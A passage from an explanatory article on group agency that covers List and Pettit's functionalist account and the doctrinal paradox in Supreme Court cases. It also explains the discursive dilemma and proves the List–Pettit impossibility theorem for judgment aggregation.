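# Group agency: whether a collective can hold beliefs and goals that its members lack

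## What it takes for a group to be an agent

Group agency is the capacity of an organised collective, such as a company, a court, a church or a state, to act as one agent with beliefs and goals of its own. People assume this capacity in everyday speech, and many social scientists assume it in their work. Economists model the firm as a rational actor, and theorists of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. Philosophers ask whether such talk is literally true. In *Group agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) argue that there really are group agents "over and above" the individuals who compose them. They present this claim as unmysterious, since a group agent in their sense consists only of people and the way they work together. The puzzle is how such a group could believe or want something that none of its members does.

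According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the reading of "Microsoft intends to increase profits" that comes to mind first is that the sentence is shorthand for saying that the managers, the board members or the shareholders have this intention. But we can imagine a firm in which none of them has it. The engineers enjoy the problems they work on, the sales staff want their commission, the directors want to keep their seats, and the shares sit in pension funds whose savers have never looked at the list of holdings. Budgets, bonus rules and reporting lines still steer the firm towards higher profit year after year, and it changes its prices and suppliers whenever profit falls. Either the sentence is false of this firm, or the firm wants something that none of these people wants. The example only shows what is in dispute, because real firms are seldom like this. A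 manager whose bonus depends on profit will come to want profit as a means to the bonus.

People often attribute beliefs and intentions to groups. In the introductory book *Groups as Agents*, Tollefsen (2015) cites the claims that Google "intends to develop an automated car" and that the US government believes that Syria has used chemical weapons. Verbs like "intends" and "believes" stand for attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, judgments, desires, goals or intentions, directed at a proposition or outcome.

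### What an agent is

On List and Pettit's account, an agent is a system that meets three conditions. It has representations, which are states that depict how things are around it. It has goals, which are states that depict how things are to be. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals based on its representations. In a human being, these states are beliefs and desires. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen to get it meets all three conditions.

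The account is functionalist. A state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in the system, whatever it is made of. Neurons can play that role, and perhaps so can a board's resolution together with the staff who carry it out. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), stresses that the definition is minimal. Cats and chimpanzees meet it, and it does not require consciousness or inner experience. Classifying a system as an agent also leaves open whether anyone owes it moral regard.

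List and Pettit illustrate agency with a robot whose single task is to stand objects upright on a table, an example Pettit (2023) describes again in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's receptors scan the tabletop for any glass, cup or bottle and register whether it is standing or lying on its side. When a bottle has fallen over, the robot rolls towards it, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting each movement to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. The robot sometimes fails in representation, as when odd lighting makes it misjudge where an object is, or in action, as when it knocks a bottle near the edge onto the floor. It still counts as an agent, because Pettit requires only that it be reliable in normal circumstances.

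The robot has only one goal and little or no inner life, but it has what Pettit calls purposive flexibility, the capacity to keep pursuing a goal by different means as circumstances vary. A sunflower lacks this capacity. It reliably turns to face the sun, so in a loose sense it has a purpose and achieves it, but it can adjust only to changes in the angle of the light. Pettit thinks it implausible to call the sunflower an agent, and concludes that an agent must do more than pursue a purpose. It must keep pursuing that purpose across scenarios that differ in more significant ways. To do so, it has to register what is particular about each scenario and act accordingly, so it needs representations as well as goals.

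Pettit leaves it to intuition how different the scenarios must be, so the lower boundary of agency is unclear. List accepts a thermostat as a trivial case of an agent, although it reads only one variable and switches only one device, and so seems hardly more flexible than the sunflower. This matters little for companies and courts, which cope with far more variety than either. A more serious objection is that the theory also counts too many complex systems as agents. Andric (2014), in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents*, argues that it would make a car and its driver together a rational agent over and above the driver, and that this is absurd enough to justify rejecting the theory. The objection depends on whether the car and driver together have any belief or desire that isn't simply the driver's, and the same test applies to groups and their members.

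### Collections, joint actions and group agents

Most sets of people are not agents on anyone's view. The people on Times Square at a given moment are a mere collection, and treating them as an agent would explain nothing about what happens there. A crowd that moves together may also be a mere collection. List compares a stampede to an avalanche, because the best explanation of each describes how its many small parts pushed one another. He also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a group is an agent. We presume that a human being is an agent and give up that presumption only after persistent, global irrationality, whereas a group counts as an agent only if treating its behaviour as driven by beliefs and desires makes systematic sense of it.

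Joint action is harder to tell from group agency. In Pettit's example, a child is in danger in the water off a beach. Each of the bathers wants to save the child, but nobody is able or willing to try alone. The obvious plan is to form a human chain into the sea, and anyone who starts it can count on enough others to join. All of this is plain to everyone present, so they form the chain and bring the child in. They have done something together that none of them did individually, and Pettit is willing to say that the group had beliefs, desires and intentions in that situation.

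He then asks what the group would have done if a life raft had been lying on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and had found the child on a crumbling cliff edge. We can guess what helpful individuals would probably have thought of, but nothing about the group as such answers the question, and there may be no answer. The bathers had a plan for one emergency but no "plan for making plans", in Pettit's phrase, which would be a settled way of working out together what to do when the situation is different.

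If a lifeboat crew were on the same beach, the question about the raft would have at least a partial answer. The crew has standing orders, a coxswain whose decision counts as the crew's, and a drill for each piece of equipment. These drills would be the same next year even if half the members were replaced. Pettit borrows a term from decision theory and says that a group agent has a kinematics, which is a basis for updating its attitudes as circumstances change that survives changes of personnel. There can then be a fact about what the group would do in situations that never arise, provided its procedures equip it for them.

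By this standard, workers who strike together and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good are joint actors, but List holds that the agents are still the individuals. Joint action may still be part of group agency, since organised groups often act through it. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of collective action, sets a much lower threshold. On her account, as List summarises it, people who act jointly create a "plural subject" that holds the intention behind the action. List answers that individuals' ordinary beliefs about one another already explain how they coordinate, and that positing a new subject for every joint action adds too many entities. This is an objection on grounds of economy, so Gilbert's view remains a possible description of the bathers. Even so, the raft shows a real difference between the bathers and the lifeboat crew, whichever of them we call a subject.

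### What the members have to contribute

Every animal is an agent made of cells that are not agents themselves, but whose interactions make the whole animal perceptive and responsive. An ant colony or a beehive is closer to a human organisation, because ants and bees are themselves agents. Pettit nonetheless likens the insects to cells, because what each ant does for the colony follows a more or less mechanical programme over which it has no discretion. Together, these routines keep the colony going when food, nesting sites and enemies change. A flock of foraging birds may need even less from each bird, only a tendency to move towards any food it detects and to stay within a certain distance of its neighbours.

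Pettit assumes that people could not form a group agent in this way through some alignment of which they were unaware. We regard whatever a person does that contributes to a group's purpose as that person's own action, something to blame, justify or excuse, rather than as a reflex. He notes that this may put him at odds with the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who often wrote of social facts as a coercion that works below awareness. Pettit relies on how people think of their own conduct, and they might be wrong about it in particular cases. But his assumption fits the organisations in dispute well enough, since people who sit on a board of directors, for example, do so knowingly.

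Human group agents therefore depend on what Pettit calls acquiescence. Members play the parts the organisation gives them and accept that others will play theirs. A shareholder at the annual meeting and a worker on the shop floor both do this, and neither needs to understand very well how the whole organisation works.

Pettit requires acquiescence to be intentional, but only in a secondary sense, which covers effects that people knowingly accept without aiming at them. A climber who sets out for dangerous mountains knows that the trip puts her health at risk. She does not aim at the risk, and may regret it, but she takes it on knowingly. Similarly, an employee may follow instructions purely to earn a wage, so long as she foresees that doing so helps the company. Someone who did not foresee even that would hardly count as a member.

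Acquiescence does not have to be voluntary. In the stronger of Pettit's two senses, an action is voluntary if the person had at least one acceptable alternative, and in the weaker sense, if the person does it willingly. Workers who sign on because they would otherwise starve have no acceptable alternative, though they will probably sign willingly if the pay is generous and unwillingly if the terms are exploitative. A company made up entirely of unwilling workers could still be a group agent.

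Acquiescence requires only that members knowingly do their part, which they may do for all sorts of reasons. If membership required them to share the group's goals, a firm whose employees do not care about its profits would be impossible by definition. List similarly writes that each member of a group agent may share at most a commitment to some "sub-plan". On his view, even deep and lasting conflict among members over what the group should aim at does not count against its agency, provided that explaining what the group does still requires treating it as an agent.

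Acquiescence also helps explain how a group agent can form in the first place. In Pettit's earlier work, a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because the individuals seem unable to take that step unless they are already an agent. If founding a group requires only acquiescence, each founder can accept a procedure, and the others' parts in it, as an individual. Founding a club would then be a joint action much like forming the chain on the beach, and the club would become an agent once its procedure was running.

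### Three kinds of collective attitude

Statements about what a group thinks are ambiguous even when everyone agrees who belongs to the group. List distinguishes three possible meanings, which he calls aggregate, common and corporate attitudes.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes that some rule or statistic produces. When a pollster reports that teenagers like Facebook, or a journalist that climate scientists believe in human-induced warming, the report concerns an aggregate attitude. The summary depends on the rule, since a majority vote and an average can give different results from the same people. It need not come from asking anyone, either. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market of 2012, traders could buy a bet that paid one dollar if Barack Obama won and nothing if he lost. For a trader who gives Obama a probability *x* of winning, the expected payoff in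 dollars is

*x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × 0 = *x*,

so a risk-neutral trader who puts the chance at 0.6 will pay up to 60 cents. One can read the market price as the traders' aggregate degree of belief, and it duly fell when Obama seemed to do worse than Mitt Romney in their first televised debate.

A common attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. A banknote keeps its value because of common beliefs. List shows why the higher levels of belief matter with a well-known story about two generals. Camped on opposite hills, they will win only if they attack together, but they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. One general sends a plan and cannot know that it has arrived. The other sends a confirmation and cannot know that it has arrived. However often the messenger gets through, some level is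 always missing, so neither general will risk the attack. The bathers could form common attitudes because all of them could see the child, the water and one another.

A corporate attitude is an attitude that a collective holds as an agent. List's candidates for collectives with such attitudes include the United States Supreme Court, commercial corporations, universities and states. This definition would be circular if group agents were in turn defined only as the holders of corporate attitudes. Functionalism avoids the circle by defining a corporate belief or goal as whichever state of the organisation plays the role of a belief or goal in guiding what the organisation does. Because corporate attitudes guide action, they have to be reasonably coherent. If an organisation's guiding states were thoroughly incoherent, there would be no reason to call it an agent. A poll, by contrast, can be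 inconsistent without harm because nobody acts on it merely because it is a poll.

The dispute over group agency is about corporate attitudes, but aggregate and common attitudes can easily seem to support List and Pettit's claim that a group can hold attitudes its members lack. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and another at 0.8. Their aggregate attitude is the average, 0.5, a degree of belief that neither of them has. But no one need act on that average, and it may exist only in the notes of whoever calculated it. A group can also appear to have a common attitude that its members lack. According to List, psychologists have found that university students believe other students are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are themselves. In the extreme case, every member privately rejects something but supposes that the rest accept it, so they all behave as if they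 accepted it too. A hated regime can last a long time this way. But each individual holds the false belief, and it tends to collapse once a few people speak up. A corporate attitude that no member shared would be different because it would guide the group's actions through the group's own procedures, and it could survive even if everyone knew exactly what everyone else thought.

### The summative view

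Anthony Quinton denied that groups have any such attitudes. In a 1975 address to the Aristotelian Society, which List quotes, he allowed that people ascribe beliefs and emotions to groups but held that these ways of speaking are "plainly metaphorical". He claimed that ascribing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. For example, someone who says the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is, on his view, claiming only that "all or most" of its workers are determined to do so. Gilbert called attitudes of this kind "summative". In List's terms, Quinton recognised only aggregate attitudes.

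He seems to be right about the working class. It has no procedure for making decisions, and it is hard to see what its determination could be other than the determination of workers. The word "always" makes his view bold, because it extends the view to the Supreme Court.

The view fits some psychological findings badly as an account of what people mean. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) found that people are sometimes willing to attribute a mental state to a group as a whole. In the experiments in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (2019), participants read about a company and rated how much agency it had and how much its members had. They gave the company more agency than its members when it seemed tightly knit, and less when it seemed loosely knit. The ratings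 should not differ in this way if talk about the company is only indirect talk about its people. However, the participants were rating a general capacity rather than ascribing a particular belief, and Quinton could attribute the whole pattern to the influence of a metaphor. What people are willing to say about companies cannot settle whether companies have minds.

A better test would be a group that plainly acts on an attitude most of its members lack. List's example is the state, whose intelligence services may lead it to act on beliefs about matters that most citizens have never thought about. This is awkward for Quinton's "all or most", but a defender can easily reply that the belief belongs to the officials who handle the matter, and that for this purpose they are the members who count. This reply works whenever somebody in the organisation holds the attitude. It would fail if a group,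 following a procedure that all its members had accepted, acted on a judgment that every one of them rejected. Such cases can arise because majority opinion on connected questions can be inconsistent even when each voter is consistent, and a group that has to act cannot always follow its majorities.

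## How a group can reach a judgment that every member rejects

The law professors Kornhauser and Sager (2004) recall in *The Many as One* that they discovered the problem while studying courts with several judges. The judges on such a court can vote on each issue in the case and let the law determine the outcome, or they can vote directly on the outcome. The two methods usually give the same result. When they don't, Kornhauser and Sager call it the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that connects the issues to the outcome.

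*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes a tort case, in which someone claims damages for an injury. Three judges must find the defendant liable if, and only if, the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant's negligence cause the injury? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
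| Did the defendant owe a duty of care? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court counts only the votes in the last row and finds the defendant not liable, two votes to one. Under a premise-based procedure, it counts the votes on cause and on duty. Each question gets two yes votes, so the court finds the defendant liable. The procedures give opposite results even though all three judges reasoned correctly from their own views.

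### Two decisions of the US Supreme Court

The votes on the issues and on the outcome came apart in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante, in prison for another crime, told a fellow inmate that he had murdered his stepdaughter. The inmate was a paid FBI informant, who had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. An Arizona jury heard the confession and convicted him. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the confession was coerced and, if so, whether the conviction could stand anyway because using the confession was a "harmless error", one that made no difference to the verdict. Some justices thought that courts should never excuse the use of a coerced confession on this ground, so there were three questions in all. The justices took these positions in the opinions, which FindLaw reproduces:

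| | Coerced confession? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on own reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | No |
| Majority | Yes (5–4) | Yes (5–4) | No (5–3) | No (5–4) |

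If every justice had voted according to his or her own reasoning, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four. The Court instead ordered a new trial because Justice Kennedy, who did not think the confession was coerced, accepted the majority's finding that it was. He did so to give the Arizona court a clear mandate in a capital case.

Kennedy's vote was unusual. According to Rogers, in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, justices have overwhelmingly voted for the outcome that follows from their own reasoning. They did so in *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), where the question was whether the constitutional right to own a handgun binds state and local governments. The challengers relied on two clauses of the Fourteenth Amendment, either of which would have been enough. Cohen (2011), in *The Paradox of McDonald v. City of Chicago*, counts a 5–4 majority against the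 Due Process Clause argument and an 8–1 majority against the Privileges or Immunities Clause argument. The challengers still won 5–4, because four justices accepted the first argument and Justice Thomas accepted the second. If the Court had decided the case by its votes on the issues, the city would have won. Cohen counts at least two dozen such paradoxes in the Court's history.

Legal scholars disagree about which method courts should use. Rogers reports that David Post and Steven Salop would have a judge give way whenever a majority of colleagues rejects an essential step in that judge's analysis. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose a "metavote", in which the judges discuss which method suits the case and then vote on the method.

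### Three workers and a safety device

In both cases some of the justices agreed with the outcome, but Pettit describes a group that adopts a conclusion none of its members accepts. The employee-owners of a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

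| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker rejects just one premise, and each rejects a different one. If they vote on the sacrifice itself, they reject it unanimously. If a chairperson instead takes a show of hands on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, every premise passes by two votes to one, so the company judges that the sacrifice is justified and buys the device.

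All three workers handled the matter, and none of them believes that the sacrifice is justified. Quinton's defenders therefore cannot say here, as they could about earlier examples, that the group's belief really belongs to whichever officials handle the matter. This leaves open whether the company's judgment reduces to the workers' judgments in some less direct way.

The example needs at least three premises. With only two, the majorities that accept them share at least one member, who accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion, as judge C does in the tort case. With three, a different pair of workers can accept each premise, so that no worker accepts all three.

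Pettit also states the general condition for the two procedures to diverge. A majority supports each premise, different majorities support different premises, and the people who belong to all of these majorities are not themselves a majority. In a group of *n* people, let *M*₁ be the set of members who accept the first premise, *M*₂ the set who accept the second, and so on up to *M*ₖ. Each set contains more than *n*/2 people, but

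|*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ … ∩ *M*ₖ| ≤ *n*/2.

This overlap contains one of the three judges in the tort case and nobody in the pay case. When any one premise is enough for the conclusion, as in *McDonald*, the same condition applies to the majorities that reject the premises. Only the four dissenters, a minority of the nine justices, rejected both constitutional arguments.

### Beyond the courtroom

The law requires judges to decide cases by reference to particular issues. Pettit generalises the problem in three ways, first by pointing out that many other groups are in a similar position. A promotions committee has criteria, trustees have instructions, and a company's board may have to follow policies that the shareholders endorsed. Other groups, such as churches and political movements, want common grounds for justifying what they do, even if nobody requires this of them. In any of these groups, the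 members' votes on the reasons may conflict with their votes on the decision.

However, the problem does not arise for every group that votes. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food. Patricia prefers the bistro's food and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. A majority holds that the quality of the food should decide, a majority holds that the rib restaurant has the better food, and a majority votes for the bistro. The friends should obviously go to the bistro, and it would be odd to tell Jane that her reason doesn't count.

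Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, distinguish preferences from judgments, and the example depends on this distinction. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong and neither has a reason to reconsider. But if one judges that meat is healthier and the other that fish is, at least one of them is wrong. The friends are only combining preferences, while the workers are judging whether a danger is serious and whether a device works, so the workers can't set their reasons aside so easily.

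Even groups that do make judgments often have no agreed reasons for them. Members vote for the same policy on different grounds, so they have no shared list of premises to vote on. Pettit replies that such a group can still face the problem over time, because its earlier decisions will serve as the premises. His example is a political party that holds three majority votes. In March it promises not to raise taxes. In June it promises to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things.

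| | March: raise taxes? | June: spend more on defence? | September: spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No (spend less) |
| Member B | No | No (spend less) | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a budget that adds up. A would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes to spend more on both. But the party's majorities oppose higher taxes while supporting more spending on both defence and everything else, which does not add up if the party cannot borrow, as the example seems to assume. This conflict can arise without the members agreeing on any reasons for their positions.

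The party also illustrates Pettit's remaining generalisation, that most groups can reason backwards from a conclusion they reject to the denial of a premise. It could keep its earlier promises and vote down the September proposal, as a premise-based procedure would require. It could also let the September vote stand and withdraw the promise on taxes or the one on defence. Judges do not normally have this option, since disliking a verdict does not entitle them to revise the finding on negligence that led to it.

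Pettit therefore sees the choice between premises and conclusion as part of a wider one. A group can follow its majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule its majority. He calls this the discursive dilemma rather than a paradox, because having to make a hard choice is not strictly paradoxical. A group could try to avoid the dilemma by requiring unanimity, but then it would often be unable to decide. It could also refuse to draw out the implications of what it has said, but Pettit assumes groups will not do this. List and Pettit have proved a theorem that extends the difficulty to voting rules other than majority rule.

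### Why groups are supposed to choose consistency

The existence of a dilemma does not tell us how groups will respond to it. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose will, as he puts it, "collectivize reason", meaning that they will hold the group's judgments as a whole to the standards of reason. For simplicity, he assumes that all members have an equal vote. The main argument runs as follows:

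1. People who coordinate their actions around a common purpose have to endorse judgments about how to act, for instance about what opportunities they have and what the best means are.
2. This usually takes explicit discussion, unlike a tug-of-war, so over time the group builds up a record of judgments.
3. In some new cases, only one judgment will be consistent with that record, or coherent with it in some looser way.
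4. The group will therefore have to choose between following its members' current views and keeping its judgments consistent.
5. A group that tolerates inconsistency cannot promote its purpose effectively or credibly, because actions based on conflicting judgments cannot all advance that purpose, and the group cannot present them as doing so.
6. Every such group needs to be effective and to present itself as effective, or it will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders.
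7. So every group with a purpose is bound to try to form judgments that are consistent as a set, and to act on them.

Pettit also argues that most such groups will use something like a premise-based procedure. If a party dropped an old promise whenever a new vote conflicted with it, nobody would take its promises seriously. So its past judgments have to settle some of its later ones, even if it occasionally reverses an earlier judgment.

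The claim that groups will inevitably face the dilemma seems too strong. If the same consistent faction wins every vote, the group's judgments are that faction's judgments, so they are consistent too. The dilemma arises only when different people win on different questions. This will probably happen eventually in a large organisation that keeps records for decades, but it may never happen in a small club.

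The case for premise-based procedures is also weaker when members are unsure of their judgments. Kornhauser and Sager point out that, if a person's grounds for two beliefs are independent, her confidence that both are true should be the product of her confidence in each. Suppose all three workers give each of the three premises a probability of 0.7. Each premise passes unanimously, but every worker thinks the probability that all three are true is only

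0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

All of them then have good reason to vote against the sacrifice, but a premise-based procedure would still commit the company to it. Kornhauser and Sager object only to a general rule in favour of voting on premises. They cite a formal result by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz that neither voting on premises nor voting on conclusions is always better at reaching the truth. Pettit can accept this and still hold that groups need to be consistent, since a group can restore consistency by giving up a premise.

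### Being consistent and appearing consistent

Pettit's argument relies on two pressures, the need to be effective and the need to seem credible. The party in his example has to avoid contradicting itself because it would become a "laughing-stock" among voters. But this gives it a reason to avoid only the contradictions that voters notice. A party can promise low taxes in one town and new hospitals in another, and hope that nobody compares the two promises. Pettit allows for this, saying that groups will feel the pressure "short of resorting to deception" and that they may sometimes live with an inconsistency "overtly or covertly". He doubts, though, that a group could generally do so and remain an effective or credible agent.

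The need to be effective is a better reason to expect real consistency. A party elected on its three promises will run short of money whether or not anyone noticed the contradiction. But this pressure applies only where the group has to act on the conflicting judgments together. In *McDonald* the Court held, by separate majorities, that the right applied to the states and that neither of the arguments for applying it worked. This inconsistency was tolerable because the parties needed only the outcome. It still caused a problem, because judges look to past decisions for reasons as well as results. Cohen notes that the usual rule for finding the binding ground of a divided court's decision, which is to take the narrowest ground among the justices in the majority, does not work for *McDonald*.

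Legislatures have even more room for inconsistency. Kornhauser and Sager imagine one that passes three laws. The first is justified only if a proposition *A* is true and another, *B*, is false. The second is justified only if both are false, and the third only if both are true. No consistent set of beliefs could justify all three laws, but legislatures generally vote on one law at a time, and their procedures do not require votes on reasons. Officials could still apply each law without difficulty if the laws dealt with different matters.

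Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, suggests reading the claim that groups are "bound to" collectivize reason as describing a practical necessity that participants face, rather than as a social scientist's prediction. To achieve what they want together, they have to make the group's judgments consistent. This reading makes better sense of the examples, in which people are deciding what to do, and it means the argument doesn't need a well-established theory of how organisations behave. But people often fail to do what their goals require, so this reading does not let us infer that any particular group will be consistent. Roth adds that Pettit still needs to explain why it is rational for an individual to take part in such a group.

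The claim that every group with a purpose will achieve consistency is therefore unproven, and it is doubtful for legislatures. But for a group to be *able* to hold a judgment its members lack, it is enough that some groups adopt a procedure like the workers' and act on the results. The workers' case is invented, and Pettit calls it "stylized", but *Fulminante* is a real decision. The court used its majority view on each issue to reach an outcome that most of its members' own reasoning opposed, though four justices supported it.

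### Does the argument assume a group agent?

Another objection is that the argument is circular. Townsend gives the example of a television station that asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want the diving to replace one of the series, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The answers have the same structure as the votes in *McDonald*, yet the viewers have nothing to correct. A different pair makes up each majority, so the totals show only that the viewers disagree. Inconsistency is a fault in a single thinker, so if we call the court or the party irrational when its majorities conflict, we seem to have assumed that it is already a single thinker, in which case the dilemma cannot explain how it became one.

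The best reply is that the members of a court or a party share a purpose and the viewers do not. This does not assume a group agent if we can explain the shared purpose in terms of individuals, and Townsend shows how Pettit can do so with joint intentions. Each member intends that they promote the purpose together and intends to do their own part, because each believes that the others have similar intentions. All of them are aware of all this. A party member who wants to win the election then has her own reason to worry about conflicting promises. Townsend adds that if the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, the same three answers would become a problem for them.

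Townsend accepts that this explains why the members feel pressure to be consistent, but he doubts whether they can respond to it as individuals. In his view, people who hand over their judgment to a group's reasoning become parts of its machinery, and nobody can intend to do that. He compares it to intending to discover by accident that one's partner is having an affair. The comparison is unconvincing because an intention to discover something by accident defeats itself, whereas a premise-based vote still works when everyone intends it. A worker who votes that the danger is serious is still giving her own opinion, and she knows how the chairperson will use it.

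Straw votes are a harder case for Pettit. In a straw vote, members vote provisionally, check whether the result conflicts with the group's other judgments, and, if it does, vote on which judgment to revise. Pettit regards this as the group reasoning about its own attitudes, and Townsend infers that the group must already be an agent to do it. But the members can notice the conflict and vote on a remedy as individuals who share a purpose. If they do this regularly and act on the results, we may call it the group's reasoning, but this does not require the group to have been an agent before the first vote.

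Townsend also mentions a possible regress in passing. Someone has to decide which questions count as premises and in what order to take them, and if the group decides this, it may need another procedure for doing so. The regress stops if the members accept a first procedure as individuals, as the founders of a club do, or if someone outside the group imposes one, as a legislature can for a new court before its judges have met.

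## Why no simple voting rule avoids the problem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can always avoid the discursive dilemma. For some combination of reasonable opinions, any such rule will fail to give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments. This is true whether the rule requires a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity, and even if it lets the smaller side win.

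### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose that *n* people, at least two, have to judge an agenda of connected propositions. It includes two unrelated propositions *p* and *q*, their conjunction *p* ∧ *q* ("*p* and *q*"), and the negation (¬) of each of these three. In the tort case, *p* is the finding on cause, *q* is the finding on duty of care, and *p* ∧ *q* amounts to liability. Each judgment is yes or no, without degrees of confidence.

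Let *J*₁ be the set of propositions that member 1 accepts, *J*₂ the set that member 2 accepts, and so on. An aggregation function *F* is a rule that turns the members' sets into one set *J* for the group:

*F*(*J*₁, *J*₂, …, *J*ₙ) = *J*.

A set of judgments is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. It is consistent if everything in it could be true at once. The theorem is that no aggregation function meets all four of the following conditions.

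Universal domain means that *F* gives a result for every combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own set is complete and consistent. A group normally adopts a procedure before it knows what its members will think about future questions, so it has reason to want one that works whatever they think. Real people often contradict themselves, but the proviso makes the theorem stronger because it means the problem arises even when every member is consistent.

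Collective rationality means that the group's set *J* is always complete and consistent as well. Pettit's argument about effectiveness gives the group a reason to be consistent. Its judgments should also be complete, because the group has to settle the questions it faces before it can act on the answers.

Anonymity is the democratic idea that every vote counts equally. It means that *J* stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments, so *J* can depend on how many members support a proposition but not on which ones.

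Systematicity means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and depends on this in the same way for every proposition. In symbols, let δᵢ(φ) be 1 if member *i* accepts the proposition φ and 0 otherwise. Then there is a single function *f* such that, for every φ on the agenda and every combination of judgments,

the group accepts φ if and only if *f*(δ₁(φ), δ₂(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1.

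People want systematicity because it treats issues even-handedly. If a majority is enough to decide whether there was negligence, it seems natural that a majority should be enough to decide whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit admit that this condition is more controversial than the others. In *Group agency* they divide it into two parts. Independence requires that the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and neutrality requires that the pattern of dependence be the same for all propositions.

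### The proof

Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group has to accept both or neither. To prove the theorem, we need only find individual opinions for which this requirement makes the group's judgments inconsistent or incomplete.

Suppose first that the group has an even number of members, *n*, and that half accept *p* while the other half accept ¬*p*. Each proposition then has *n*/2 supporters. If the group accepts both, it contradicts itself, and if it accepts neither, its judgments are incomplete.

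This may look like nothing more than the familiar problem of ties, but an odd number of members run into trouble too. Let *n* be odd and at least 3, and suppose that

- (*n* − 1)/2 members accept both *p* and *q*,
- one member accepts only *p*,
- one member accepts only *q*, and
- (*n* − 3)/2 members accept neither.

These numbers add up to *n*, and each member's opinions are consistent. Proposition *p* has (*n* − 1)/2 + 1 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters, and so does *q*. Everyone who does not accept both propositions supports ¬(*p* ∧ *q*), so it also has 1 + 1 + (*n* − 3)/2 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters. The group must therefore accept all three of *p*, *q* and ¬(*p* ∧ *q*), or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, then by completeness it must accept ¬*p*, ¬*q* and *p* ∧ *q*, which is also a contradiction. So no aggregation function satisfies all four conditions.

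| | *n* = 3 | *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both *p* and *q* | 1 | 2 |
| Accept only *p* | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only *q* | 1 | 1 |
| Accept neither | 0 | 1 |
| Supporters of *p* | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Supporters of *q* | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Supporters of ¬(*p* ∧ *q*) | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

These are the votes in the tort case when the group has three members. With five, majority rule again leads the group to accept three propositions that cannot all be true. A two-thirds rule instead leaves the group with no view about anything on the agenda, because each proposition has only three supporters out of five and its opposite has only two.

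### Why counting votes is not enough

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), the sequel to the 2002 paper, List and Pettit explain what goes wrong by comparing two courts. Each court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, and every judge accepts the doctrine that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
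|---|---|---|---|
| First court, judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First court, judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| First court, judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Second court, judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second court, judge 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second court, judge 3 | No | No | Yes |

All the judges in the first court are consistent and all the judges in the second are inconsistent, yet both courts have the same totals, with two votes to one for a valid contract, two to one for a breach and two to one against liability. A rule that uses only the totals for each proposition must therefore give the same result for both courts.

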